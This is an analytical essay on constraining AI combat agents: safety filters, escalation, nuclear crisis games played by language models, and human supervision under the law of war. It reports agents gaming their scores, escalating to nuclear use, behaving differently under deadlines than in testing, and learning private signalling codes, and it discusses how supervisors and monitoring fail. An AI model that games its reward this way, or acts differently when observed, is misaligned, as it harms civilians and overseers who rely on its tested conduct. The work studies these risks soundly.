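An agent trained without a filter may keep ordering manoeuvres that the filter won't allow. Wu and colleagues measured the effect in a game between two simulated four-legged robots. An attacker tries to reach a line before time runs out, and a defender tries to stop it. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers trained robots with four methods that discourage these violations without a filter, then tested each with and without one. A fifth method, their own, used the filter throughout training. Each entry below comes from 31,200 games, and a game counts as safe if the robot commits no violation.

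| Training method | Wins, no filter | Safe games, no filter | Wins with filter | Safe games with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice game ends at a violation | 68.1% | 69.7% | 46.0% | 69.1% |
| Fixed penalty | 51.4% | 68.9% | 41.6% | 76.6% |
| Self-adjusting penalty | 63.0% | 67.6% | 49.5% | 75.7% |
| Strict budget for violations | 22.3% | 46.9% | 30.6% | 71.4% |
| Filter present throughout training | – | – | 77.5% | 87.9% |

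Adding the filter after training lowered the win rates of three of the four methods by 10 to 22 percentage points. In a symmetric version of the game, where both robots try to score, adding it changed win rates by at most 7.4 points. The robots that trained with the filter on won most often in both versions.

This is good evidence that an air force should train its agents with the limits they will fly under, rather than add the limits at the end. It is weaker evidence that limits don't make an agent less likely to win. A violation loses this game, so a filter that prevents violations also helps the robot to win, whereas in the AlphaDogfight contest, ignoring the training rules helped Heron's agent to win. The filter was also a neural network that only approximated the ideal, and the robots that trained with it still committed a violation in about 12 percent of games.

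A mathematical result has the same restriction. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proved that a policy trained inside a perfect filter performs as well in the long run as the best policy that respects the limit. A perfect filter blocks every action that could lead to a violation and leaves all others unchanged. If the best tactic overall wins 80 percent of fights and the best one within the limit wins 60 percent, the proof guarantees only a 60 percent win rate.

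In Oh and colleagues' experiments, one type of filter prevented every violation while a simulated car learned to drive, and the car did at least as well as cars trained without a filter. That filter could treat a stopped car as safe. A fighter has to keep moving, so Guardrails uses a turn as its escape maneuver.

An agent can also come to depend on its filter. In a simulated navigation task, *CBF-RL* (2025) found that a policy trained with only a filter did well with the filter running but much worse without it. Policies trained with both a filter and a reward for safe behaviour could still reach their goal with the filter off. A combat aircraft may lose its filter to damage or a software fault, which is a reason to use penalties and run-time assurance together.

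### What a minimum distance costs

An altitude floor or a geofence costs the forward-quarter gunshot little, because an agent can usually take the shot higher up or farther from the boundary. A minimum distance between aircraft is different. Under the AlphaDogfight damage formula, an attacker that aims perfectly from 3,000 feet until it is s feet away, at a closing speed of v feet per second, does a total damage of

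(3000 − s)² / (5000v)

A kill needs a total of 1.0. An attacker that has to stop at 1,000 feet, the separation limit in the X-62A's test rules, can kill in one pass only if the closing speed is 800 feet per second or less. That is about 237 knots for each aircraft, which is slow for a fighter.

The actual loss is greater, because an aircraft has to start turning away early to pass at the permitted distance. A 9 g turn takes about 2.6 seconds to carry an aircraft 1,000 feet sideways, and in that time two jets flying at 400 knots each close about 3,500 feet. If the opponent might not turn away too, the attacker has to break off before it reaches the contest's maximum firing range of 3,000 feet, so the limit rules out the shot. With a 500-foot limit, the attacker would have to break off at about 2,500 feet and could do no more than 4 percent of the damage of a full pass.

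An enemy who learns of the limit can also exploit it by flying straight at the aircraft, making it turn away and give up its position. Wu and colleagues prove that an agent with a perfect filter can be impossible to exploit, but only if its opponent also keeps to safe manoeuvres, which an enemy pilot may not do. Their test results are more encouraging than the proof, because robots trained inside the filter also did well against robots without one. In the symmetric game, the strongest opponent tested had a win rate against them only 11 percentage points higher than its loss rate, compared with 54 to 75 points against robots trained by the other methods. But none of those opponents had trained specifically to beat the filtered robots, so the true weakness could be larger.

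Limits don't always make an agent worse. Shield AI credits its closing-speed rule with improving both precision and safety. But the published accounts of the X-62A tests don't give win rates with and without a limit, so the effect of limits on a real fighter agent's performance is unknown.

An air force could reduce that drawback by keeping the separation limit for friendly and civilian aircraft and switching it off for enemies. The protection would then depend on the aircraft identifying others correctly, which is much harder than measuring their distance.

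### What a formula can't measure

A filter needs a margin that the aircraft can calculate continuously from what it knows. Some limits fit this requirement much better than others.

| Limit | Margin | What the aircraft has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Height above the floor | Its own altitude |
| Load | Permitted g minus current g | Its own acceleration |
| Geographic area | Distance to the boundary | Its own position |
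| Separation | Distance to the other aircraft minus the minimum | Both aircraft's positions |
| Attack only lawful targets | No simple formula | Who and what is at the target, and what the attack would achieve |
| Avoid appearing to attack | No simple formula | How another government will interpret the manoeuvre |

Even the simple margins can be wrong, because a filter that has the wrong position for the aircraft will enforce the boundary in the wrong place. Hobbs and colleagues list the loss of satellite navigation among the events that could lead an aircraft to leave its permitted airspace or come too close to another aircraft.

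Some dangers also build up over time rather than starting at a fixed line. Flying quickly through the turbulent air behind another jet may be harmless, but staying in it can cause a loss of control. Hobbs and colleagues treat this as a soft constraint, which engineers encourage in training but don't strictly enforce. Under another of their soft constraints, an aircraft joining a formation should close at less than 10 feet per second when it is between 100 and 300 feet from the leader.

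Whether a target is lawful depends on facts that no sensor measures directly, such as who is inside a building and how much an attack would help. Engineers could substitute a test that the aircraft can run, such as a filter that blocks any shot unless the recognition software reports at least 95 percent confidence that the target is a military vehicle. The filter would enforce this threshold perfectly, but it couldn't guarantee that the software was right. If the software misidentified an ambulance as an armoured vehicle with at least 95 percent confidence, the filter would allow the shot.

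A manoeuvre that looks like an attack is just as hard to define, because its effect depends on who is watching. Hobbs and colleagues note that entering prohibited airspace could signal aggression that nobody intended. A geofence can prevent the entry, but not a threatening approach. Suppose a fighter flies towards a border at 1,000 feet per second under a filter with α at 0.1. The filter won't slow its approach until it is 10,000 feet (less than two miles) from the border, and until then radar operators on the other side will see a jet heading straight for them. Engineers can move the geofence back or choose a smaller α, but they can't use control theory to work out what distance the other side will find reassuring.

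## Escalation when machines are trained to win

A government that mistakes another country's routine patrol for the start of an attack could begin a fight that neither side wanted.

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study by the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Conflicts can escalate in three ways:

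- In deliberate escalation, a combatant knowingly steps up the fighting to gain an advantage, avoid defeat or warn the enemy of worse to come.
- In inadvertent escalation, a combatant acts on purpose and doesn't regard the act as an escalation, but the enemy does.
- In accidental escalation, someone makes a mistake, such as bombing the wrong target or straying across a border, or leaders fail to give their forces suitable rules and enforce them.

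When an agent flies as it was trained to and still alarms a foreign government, the result is closest to inadvertent escalation, because its own government sent the aircraft on purpose, the software worked, and nobody on its side saw any harm in the flight. If the agent had broken its operators' rules, the same manoeuvre would count as an accident.

Better rules, training and command reduce accidents, but to avoid inadvertent escalation, each side has to work out where the other's thresholds lie and make its own clear. This is already hard between people, because thresholds are subjective and can shift during a conflict. With a learned policy, commanders may also not know which manoeuvre the aircraft will fly, so they can't check it against the other side's thresholds beforehand.

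### From a training score to a crisis

The worry about agents trained to win rests on four premises:

1. A win-or-lose score gives no value to restraint or signalling.
2. An agent trained on such a score may press its advantage where a person would hold back.
3. The other side will take this as a decision by the agent's government.
4. At machine speed, neither government has time to correct the mistake.

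If all four hold, a conflict can escalate without either government choosing it. How far they hold depends on the situation, and a hypothetical encounter helps test them.

Suppose two countries, Northland and Southland, patrol the same disputed sea in peacetime. Southland sends a piloted fighter, and Northland sends an uncrewed one whose policy learned to fly in millions of simulated duels. The policy controls the manoeuvres, but only a person at Northland's base can authorise a shot.

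In a crisis, the best result for both governments is that both aircraft go home, but that was never a good result in the duels. Under the AlphaDogfight score, an agent that did no damage earned zero even if it survived, which was no better than losing. A duel is also zero-sum, so information that helps one side harms the other equally, and neither can gain by honestly revealing its plans. Both governments in a crisis lose if war breaks out, so each can gain by showing that it doesn't mean to attack. An agent trained only in duels has had no chance to learn this, so the first premise is sound for such an agent.

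### Whether the agent would press

Suppose getting behind the other fighter raises an agent's chance of winning a fight from 50 to 70 percent. Every training duel began with the fight already under way, so training rewarded the manoeuvre. On patrol, the same manoeuvre can also start a fight, because the Southland pilot may panic and fire. Say the chance of a fight is 0.1 percent if the agent keeps its distance and 1 percent if it moves in behind the pilot.

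Count a destroyed enemy aircraft as +1, a lost one as −1, and the wider cost of a clash to Northland as D. A fight from behind yields 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, minus D. A fight from a neutral position yields 0 minus D. Moving in behind therefore changes Northland's expected result by

0.01 × (0.4 − D) − 0.001 × (0 − D) = 0.004 − 0.009D

This is positive only if D is less than about 0.44, so Northland would have to consider a clash with its neighbour less bad than losing half an aircraft. The agent could not have learned this from its duels, because nothing it did in them changed the chance that a fight would start.

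Human pilots can also fly too aggressively. In 2001 the Chinese fighter pilot Wang Wei collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane and died, and in 2023 Russian pilots forced an American MQ-9 drone to crash into the Black Sea. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* cites both incidents as examples of human error or bad behaviour. An agent that reliably kept a set distance would have been safer than any of these pilots. The second premise is therefore true of disciplined pilots, but not of all pilots.

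### How the other side would read it

Southland's reaction depends partly on whether it thinks a human or an agent is flying. Suppose its commanders believe there is a 5 percent chance that Northland is preparing an attack. They would expect a close, aggressive pass half of the time if it is. Otherwise, they would expect one in 2 percent of encounters with human pilots and 20 percent of encounters with this kind of agent.

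By Bayes' rule, a close pass raises the probability of an attack to 57 percent if a person is flying, but only to 12 percent if the agent is. Southland is most likely to overreact if it wrongly assumes that the aircraft has a remote pilot. Northland could reduce that risk by announcing that software flies its patrols. But if Southland gets used to close passes, it will learn less from one that does precede an attack.

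Peaceful signals can fail too. The Southland pilot might turn away to show peaceful intentions, but in a dogfight this makes it easier for an opponent to get behind. One of Lockheed Martin's AlphaDogfight policies earned rewards for reaching that position. Burgess Laird describes a similar problem on a larger scale in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). If one side reduces its operations to make room for diplomacy, weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might treat the lull as a chance to attack.

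If the agent turns towards the Southland fighter from 10,000 feet away and closes at 1,000 feet per second, the pilot has ten seconds to react, which is too short for officials in either capital to explain anything. But once the aircraft have passed each other, the governments may have hours or days. After the 2001 collision, one pilot was dead and China was holding the American crew, yet the two governments settled the matter through diplomacy. Speed makes an incident hard to prevent, but it makes escalation hard to stop mainly when the responses are also automatic.

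### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) explored a conflict with many automatic systems through a wargame, an exercise in which people make decisions for the sides in an invented conflict. In the scenario, China had become the dominant power in its region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it (Yuna Wong, in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming*, 2020). All four countries had AI and autonomous systems.

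The speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation. Wong recalled that the machines escalated in ways people didn't expect and couldn't manage. Her team had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anybody caring, but the conflict grew until people died in the game, and the first deaths "really raised the temperature".

Players also signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. This makes it harder to distinguish inadvertent from deliberate escalation. If Northland gives its aircraft more freedom to act during a crisis, it may be making a deliberate threat that works because Northland has given up some control over what happens next.

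Wong and colleagues call their report exploratory. A single game can show a possible route to escalation, but not how likely it is. The autonomous systems existed only in the scenario, and people had to decide how they would behave, so the game is better evidence of how people might react to fast machines than of what a trained agent would do.

Fast machines could cause escalation even before they act. Laird argues that a government might strike first if it fears that a sudden, machine-speed attack would leave it too weak to respond. This danger comes from the machines' capabilities, so it would exist even if every agent behaved with perfect restraint.

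### Flash crashes and flash wars

Some analysts fear a "flash war", in which automated forces react to each other faster than people can intervene. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes this as a risk that writers on military AI commonly expect. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) warns that people could lose control over escalation and find it much harder to end a war.

The name comes from the "flash crash" in American financial markets on 6 May 2010. According to the SEC's official report, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, major share indices were already down more than 4 percent that afternoon when they fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes. They recovered almost as quickly.

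One cause was a program selling E-Minis (futures contracts on a share index) for a fund manager. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2.32 and 2.45 pm. Other firms' algorithms traded contracts back and forth as prices fell. At 2.45 and 28 seconds, an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and prices began to recover, even though the program kept selling until 2.51.

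Speed is dangerous when combined with rules that call for answering every attack with a larger one. As a simple model, suppose each side answers an attack with one r times as large, and each response takes ten seconds, so there are 30 responses in five minutes. If r is 1.2, the last response is about 237 times as large as the first attack. If r is 0.8, each response is smaller than the one before, and all the attacks together add up to only about five times the first. Faster responses would make the conflict grow faster in the first case and die out sooner in the second.

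The analogy with the stock market fails in several ways. The exchange could pause trading for everyone at once, and after the crash the SEC extended this protection to individual shares. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes a rule that stops trading in a share across all American markets for five minutes if its price moves by 10 percent within five minutes. Countries at war have no common authority to stop both sides, and a side that pauses alone may be destroyed. Exchanges could also cancel some of the most extreme trades of the day, but nobody can undo the sinking of a ship.

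In other respects, war should be less prone to such loops. A trading program can send thousands of orders a second, but an aircraft needs minutes or hours to reach its target and runs out of missiles. The analogy with trading fits best where weapons are already close together and are allowed to respond automatically. It fits the encounter between Northland and Southland poorly because a person has to authorise every shot.

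### Nuclear crises played by language models

Much of the experimental evidence on how machines behave in crises comes from language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models differ greatly from combat agents, but researchers can put them in charge of imaginary countries and watch what they do.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five off-the-shelf models in this role, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reports that all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. The model that escalated most was the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.

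*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with human experts in a two-move game about a crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers asked them to simulate a discussion among the players or just state the team's decision. These models are now several generations old.

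Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer language models in a longer and more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, totaling 329 turns, as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. On each turn, both players simultaneously announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

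At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent). In 76 percent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear strike. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making a concession. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, when the game's random accidents escalated a less extreme choice. The opponent saw only the resulting attack and could not tell that it was an accident.

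Deadlines had a large effect. Without one, GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in only 17 percent of its games and lost all four against the other models. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold in every game and won six out of eight. Someone who had tested it only in open-ended games would have thought it much more restrained than it was.

### Where the escalation came from

Payne's scoring rules are one possible explanation for these results. Each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A lead of five points won the game outright. A player who made a concession therefore lost ground unless the opponent made an equal or larger one. As with collisions at AlphaDogfight, the rules gave little weight to the harm from nuclear attacks, which matters a great deal outside the game. The attacks damaged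 both sides' forces, but a player could still win by making them.

The score can't fully explain the models' behaviour, because the three models differed under the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played itself in one open-ended scenario, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. Payne suspects that training on human feedback made the model reluctant to escalate until it faced certain defeat.

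In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) point instead to the texts that models learn from. Published work on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private. Panda and Reddie conclude that these games provide evidence about language models but not about how human leaders would behave.

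League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a different result with a slightly changed game. AI players led two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, in a border crisis and set their own aims. They avoided war, even when the researchers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. But when Red received an explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, the game ended in nuclear strikes. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players could also describe their moves freely, while those in Payne's study chose from a menu, so League and Dawson can't tell which difference mattered. They propose running a few hundred games with one model, varying the goal and the type of move separately.

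A much larger study also found less nuclear use, though its models answered separate questions rather than playing out a crisis. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8 and 23 percent of the time. The highest rate of actual use was 1.9 percent.

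This rate isn't directly comparable with Payne's 95 percent, because his figure counts whole games, which averaged about 31 decisions each. If decisions were independent, a model that used nuclear weapons in 1.9 percent of them would do so at least once in about 45 percent of such games. The rest of the difference may come from the models, the scenarios, the scoring or the back-and-forth between opponents.

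Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times with the options in random order, and a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

### What carries over to combat agents

A language model learns mainly from human writing, reads a description of a crisis and replies in words. A dogfighting agent learns from simulated fights, not from books on nuclear strategy, so any bias in those books can't affect it directly. The rate of nuclear use in Payne's games therefore doesn't predict how often a combat agent would attack.

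The influence of the score is more relevant. Payne's models did not train on his game, but a combat agent would train on its score. In the open-ended games, Claude escalated far more than GPT-5.2 and won all six it played against the other two models. Training or selecting a model on those results would have favoured Claude's behaviour over GPT-5.2's restraint. League and Dawson's experiment also suggests that an explicit goal of winning can change behaviour, but it is too small to prove this.

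GPT-5.2's response to deadlines suggests that a combat agent that holds back with plenty of fuel and a strong position may act differently when it is short of fuel or about to lose. Engineers would have to test it in those conditions too. Language models could also influence combat agents by advising the commanders who decide when to send them.

### When the aircraft has no crew

Replacing pilots with machines can also calm a crisis. Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested this in *Wargame of Drones*, using an experiment with a comparison group, which a single wargame lacks. Teams of national security professionals had to respond to the loss of an American military aircraft. The scenarios were nearly identical, but some teams learned that the aircraft was a drone and others that it had a crew, as he explained in War on the Rocks.

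Teams of senior officers in Lin-Greenberg's war games escalated less after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, an account of a talk he gave, reports that no team that lost a drone proposed a retaliatory strike, while every team that lost a crewed aircraft chose to retaliate.

On 20 June 2019, at a time of high tension, Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large and expensive surveillance drone. The World (2022) argues that the incident did not start a war because the aircraft was a drone. President Trump said he had called off a strike on Iran because it would have killed about 150 people, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. His account supports Lin-Greenberg's theory, but it also shows that the United States came close to retaliating.

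In both the games and the real case, the side that held back had lost only a machine. In the encounter over the disputed sea, the greater danger is to the Southland pilot. If that pilot shoots down Northland's fighter, Northland may well hold back too. If the agent causes a collision that kills the pilot, Lin-Greenberg's results for crewed aircraft are the better guide to Southland's response. RAND's wargame also changed when people died. Uncrewed aircraft are therefore most likely to calm a crisis when they meet other uncrewed aircraft.

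Governments may also take more risks when they have no pilots to lose. Lin-Greenberg expects drones to make confrontations more frequent but generally less intense. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, warn that such low-intensity conflicts could grow into wider wars. If losing a crewed aircraft led to a wider conflict 10 percent of the time and losing a drone did so 2 percent of the time, drones would increase the total risk only if they caused more than five times as many shootdowns.

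*How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, from the MIT Security Studies Program, quotes Lin-Greenberg calling drone incidents "new rungs on the escalation ladder". They let governments respond more strongly than with a protest but less dangerously than by killing people. This lower danger can also weaken deterrence, since an enemy may doubt that a country would go to war over a machine. Wong and colleagues found that crewed systems may be better at deterring an attack.

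### Putting restraint into the score or the orders

Engineers can also train an agent on peaceful patrols, not just duels, and penalize the start of a fight in the reward function. In the earlier example, if D is 100 aircraft, Northland loses an average of 0.1 aircraft per encounter by keeping its distance and almost 1 by moving in behind the other fighter. An agent trained with these values would learn to hold back without a specific rule against approaching.

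To do this well, engineers need to know how often a close pass would make a real pilot fire, but such events are too rare to provide good data. Self-play won't supply the answer either, because two copies of an agent might learn to signal peace in a private code, like those of the Hanabi players, that a human pilot would not recognise. An enemy could also exploit an agent that always gives way, just as it could exploit a minimum distance.

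For patrols, clear orders may be easier and more reliable. Northland could require its aircraft to keep a mile away from crewed aircraft, never point their noses at them, and fly with locked weapons. A filter can enforce these rules using the positions of the two aircraft, without estimating what the other pilot thinks. The rules wouldn't prevent every misunderstanding, but they would rule out the close pass in the example.

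Northland could benefit from such rules even if Southland refused to adopt any. Suppose Southland answers every attack with one 1.4 times as large, while Northland's rules limit its answers to 0.6 times the size of Southland's attacks. Each full exchange then shrinks the attacks to 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84 of their previous size, so the conflict dies down. This assumes that Southland doesn't respond to Northland's restraint by attacking harder.

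Experts reached a similar conclusion in a wargame that the Center for a New American Security ran with the Hoover Institution. The scenario was a crisis in the South China Sea with many uncrewed craft on both sides. Breaking Defense reports that the participants favoured safety rules for American and allied craft even if China rejected them or broke its promises. Tom Shugart, who convened the game, thought the United States would give up little because it would probably program its craft to follow such rules anyway.

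Peacetime rules help less once a war has started and commanders lift them. Laird imagines NATO using autonomous swarms against Russian air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad to help drive back an invasion of the Baltic states. NATO might see this as an ordinary part of a conventional campaign, but because Russia's nuclear forces rely on some of the same networks, Russia might fear an attack on those forces and consider using nuclear weapons before it loses them. The swarm could cause this reaction even if every agent hit only the targets on its list. Crewed aircraft attacking the same targets could cause it too, but a slower campaign would give the two sides more time to talk.

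## Human oversight and the law of autonomous weapons

A slower campaign gives two governments more time to talk, but talking helps only if someone can still hold the weapons back. People can keep that power over an aircraft flown by a learned policy in three ways:

- They can approve each attack. The aircraft may find the target and line up the shot, but it waits for permission to fire.
- They can supervise it with a power to stop. The aircraft attacks unless the supervisor intervenes.
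- They can set limits beforehand, such as an area, a period and a type of target, and let the aircraft fight within them.

The first arrangement is often called "human in the loop" and the second "human on the loop". Just Security matches these terms to two categories in Pentagon policy, semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons. According to the definitions that DefenseScoop (2023) quotes, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon can select its own targets, but an operator can override it.

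How much a person can do in each role depends on the time available. A supervisor on the ground might need six seconds to intervene: one for the aircraft's data to arrive, four to understand the situation and decide, and one for the order to travel back. A missile that averages 3,000 feet per second takes about a minute to fly 30 nautical miles, and a planned strike may take hours or days to prepare.

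| | Gun pass (3 seconds) | Missile engagement (about a minute) | Planned strike (hours or days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each attack | Only before the aircraft come into range | Before launch | Before take-off, with time to check the target |
| Supervise and stop | Too late once the pass begins | Before launch, and afterwards if the missile accepts new orders | Until shortly before the weapon hits |
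| Set limits beforehand | Works if the limits fit the fight | Works if the limits fit the fight | Works, but the facts may change on the way |

In a three-second head-on pass, the two aircraft close at about 833 feet per second. To stop the attack before the first shot at 3,000 feet, the supervisor would have to start considering whether to intervene at about 8,000 feet, when the agent may not yet have chosen to attack.

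A pilot on board can respond much faster. Suppose the agent aims perfectly but can't fire until the pilot presses a button. Under the AlphaDogfight damage formula, most of the damage comes late in the pass, so a short delay reduces it only slightly. If the pilot presses the button t seconds after the opponent comes into range, the share of the damage lost is (t/3)², which is 3 percent for half a second, 11 percent for one second and 44 percent for two seconds. A full pass at this speed does 1.5 damage and a kill takes 1.0, so the agent can still win in one pass if the pilot approves within about 1.7 seconds.

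A system that needs human approval can therefore keep most of the advantage of precise aim, provided the person is close by and ready. But pressing a button within half a second is closer to a reflex than a judgement. It confirms that the pilot still wants the attack, but leaves no time to check whether the other aircraft is an enemy, so the pilot has to establish that earlier.

### When supervision removes the advantage

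Human oversight poses a dilemma for defenders of learned tactics. If an agent's advantage lies in acting faster than people, or in ways they don't understand, a supervisor who checks every move will remove part of that advantage, while one who approves moves without checking them will add little safety.

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story. The doctrine says a human currently initiates each action, but it envisions future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

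The dilemma is weakest where the agent's advantage comes from how well it carries out an attack, because a person can still decide whether to fight. A pilot who has identified an enemy and decided to attack can let the agent move the controls to aim, much as pilots already leave the last part of an attack to a homing missile.

An agent is harder to supervise when it has a more accurate picture of the battle than its supervisor, who may overrule it for bad reasons. If both rely on the same sensor, its errors will go undetected. The supervisor can catch them only with a separate source of information, such as another radar or a list of friendly flights.

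A commander can settle the agent's attitude to risk in advance, through the value that the reward function gives to each side's aircraft.

An opaque plan is different, because extra time may not help anyone to check it. Imagine an agent that commands 40 drones and sends half of them away from the battle. The supervisor can't tell whether this is a brilliant manoeuvre or a mistake. Say the agent's unfamiliar plans are good 80 percent of the time, a good plan gains 1, a bad one costs L, and a rejected plan gains and costs nothing. Carrying out every plan yields 0.8 − 0.2L on average. A supervisor who rejects 60 percent of the bad plans, but also 30 percent of the good ones, changes the average to

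0.7 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.2L = 0.56 − 0.08L

This is an improvement only if L, the harm from a bad plan divided by the gain from a good one, is greater than 2. A supervisor who can't tell good plans from bad, and rejects 30 percent of both, helps only if L is greater than 4. Above 4, however, the agent's plans do more harm than good on average, so the commander would do better not to use it.

Before approving an opaque plan, a supervisor can still check which targets the drones will attack, where they will fly and how many civilians live below. Nobody has to understand the tactics to see that a plan that would bomb a hospital is unacceptable, however well it works. People can therefore judge the effects of an opaque plan more reliably than its military merit.

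### Supervisors who trusted the machine

Even a supervisor with enough time may not use it well. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

On 23 March a Patriot battery fired on a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the Tornado had not responded to an electronic request to identify itself. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry (2004) found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and did not prepare them to identify false alarms. On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after the system mistook it for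 a ballistic missile.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the system operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software, and it called for more human involvement. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties near some 60 Patriot units, which gave the system millions of chances to make a mistake. If there were one million chances, two shootdowns would be a failure rate of two in a million. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is lower than that, testers would need about 1.5 million encounters without a failure.

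Engineers wrote Patriot's classification rules, so its errors did not come from reinforcement learning, but the Tornado case is still a direct warning about supervision. The Patriot crew had the authority to hold fire and much more time than a gun pass would allow, but they had no independent reason to doubt the system's output.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 2024) studied it in 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some received advice from an AI system and others from a human analyst, with descriptions that made the adviser sound more or less competent.

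In a survey of the public, people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little more were more likely to trust it too much, and this bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser also affected whether people changed their answers. If soldiers behave the same way, a short course on AI could make them worse supervisors than no course would. But a trained air-defence crew might react differently from survey participants when lives are at stake.

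The Pentagon has few people working on such problems. Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the department's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten positions by February 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told the newspaper that service members need to recognise when delegating a decision to a machine is inappropriate, and not simply defer to it.

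The GAO also surveyed officials from ten military AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor it continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some projects were at an early stage, so these answers may change. But an air force with a fleet of frozen combat agents would rely on monitoring to notice that an enemy had found a flaw.

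### What the law of war requires

International humanitarian law, which governs how armed forces fight, applies to autonomous weapons (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026), but it has no special rule on learned tactics. Much of the relevant law is in the First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Türkiye have not joined that treaty, but many of its rules also bind states as customary law.

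The rule of distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. An unfamiliar manoeuvre usually doesn't affect whether an attack complies, since a head-on gun attack on an enemy fighter is as lawful as one from behind. The rule does matter when the fight changes, such as when an enemy pilot bails out. The law forbids attacks on people parachuting from an aircraft in distress, and an agent trained in a simulator without parachutes would not have learned to spare them.

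An agent could learn tactics that are unlawful in themselves. If its training opponents never fire at airliners, it might discover that flying like an airliner keeps it safe until it attacks. Pretending to be a civilian to kill or injure an enemy is perfidy, which the law forbids, while misleading an enemy about which way an aircraft will turn is a lawful ruse. A reward function that measured only wins would reward both when they succeeded, so engineers would have to exclude unlawful deception from the agent's options.

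Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Applying this rule requires a commander to estimate the harm in advance. An F-16's gun fires about 100 shells a second, so a three-second pass sends about 300 towards the target, and those that miss fall to the surface below. A commander can approve such passes over open sea without knowing how the agent will fly them, but over a city the harm depends on where the agent aims and how low it takes the fight.

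Attackers must also take feasible precautions, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. Nobody on the ground can cancel a gun pass that lasts three seconds. The precautions therefore have to be either a check of the target before the pass or software that can recognise the mistake.

Article 36 of the Additional Protocol requires parties to determine, before using a new weapon, whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party but also reviews its weapons.

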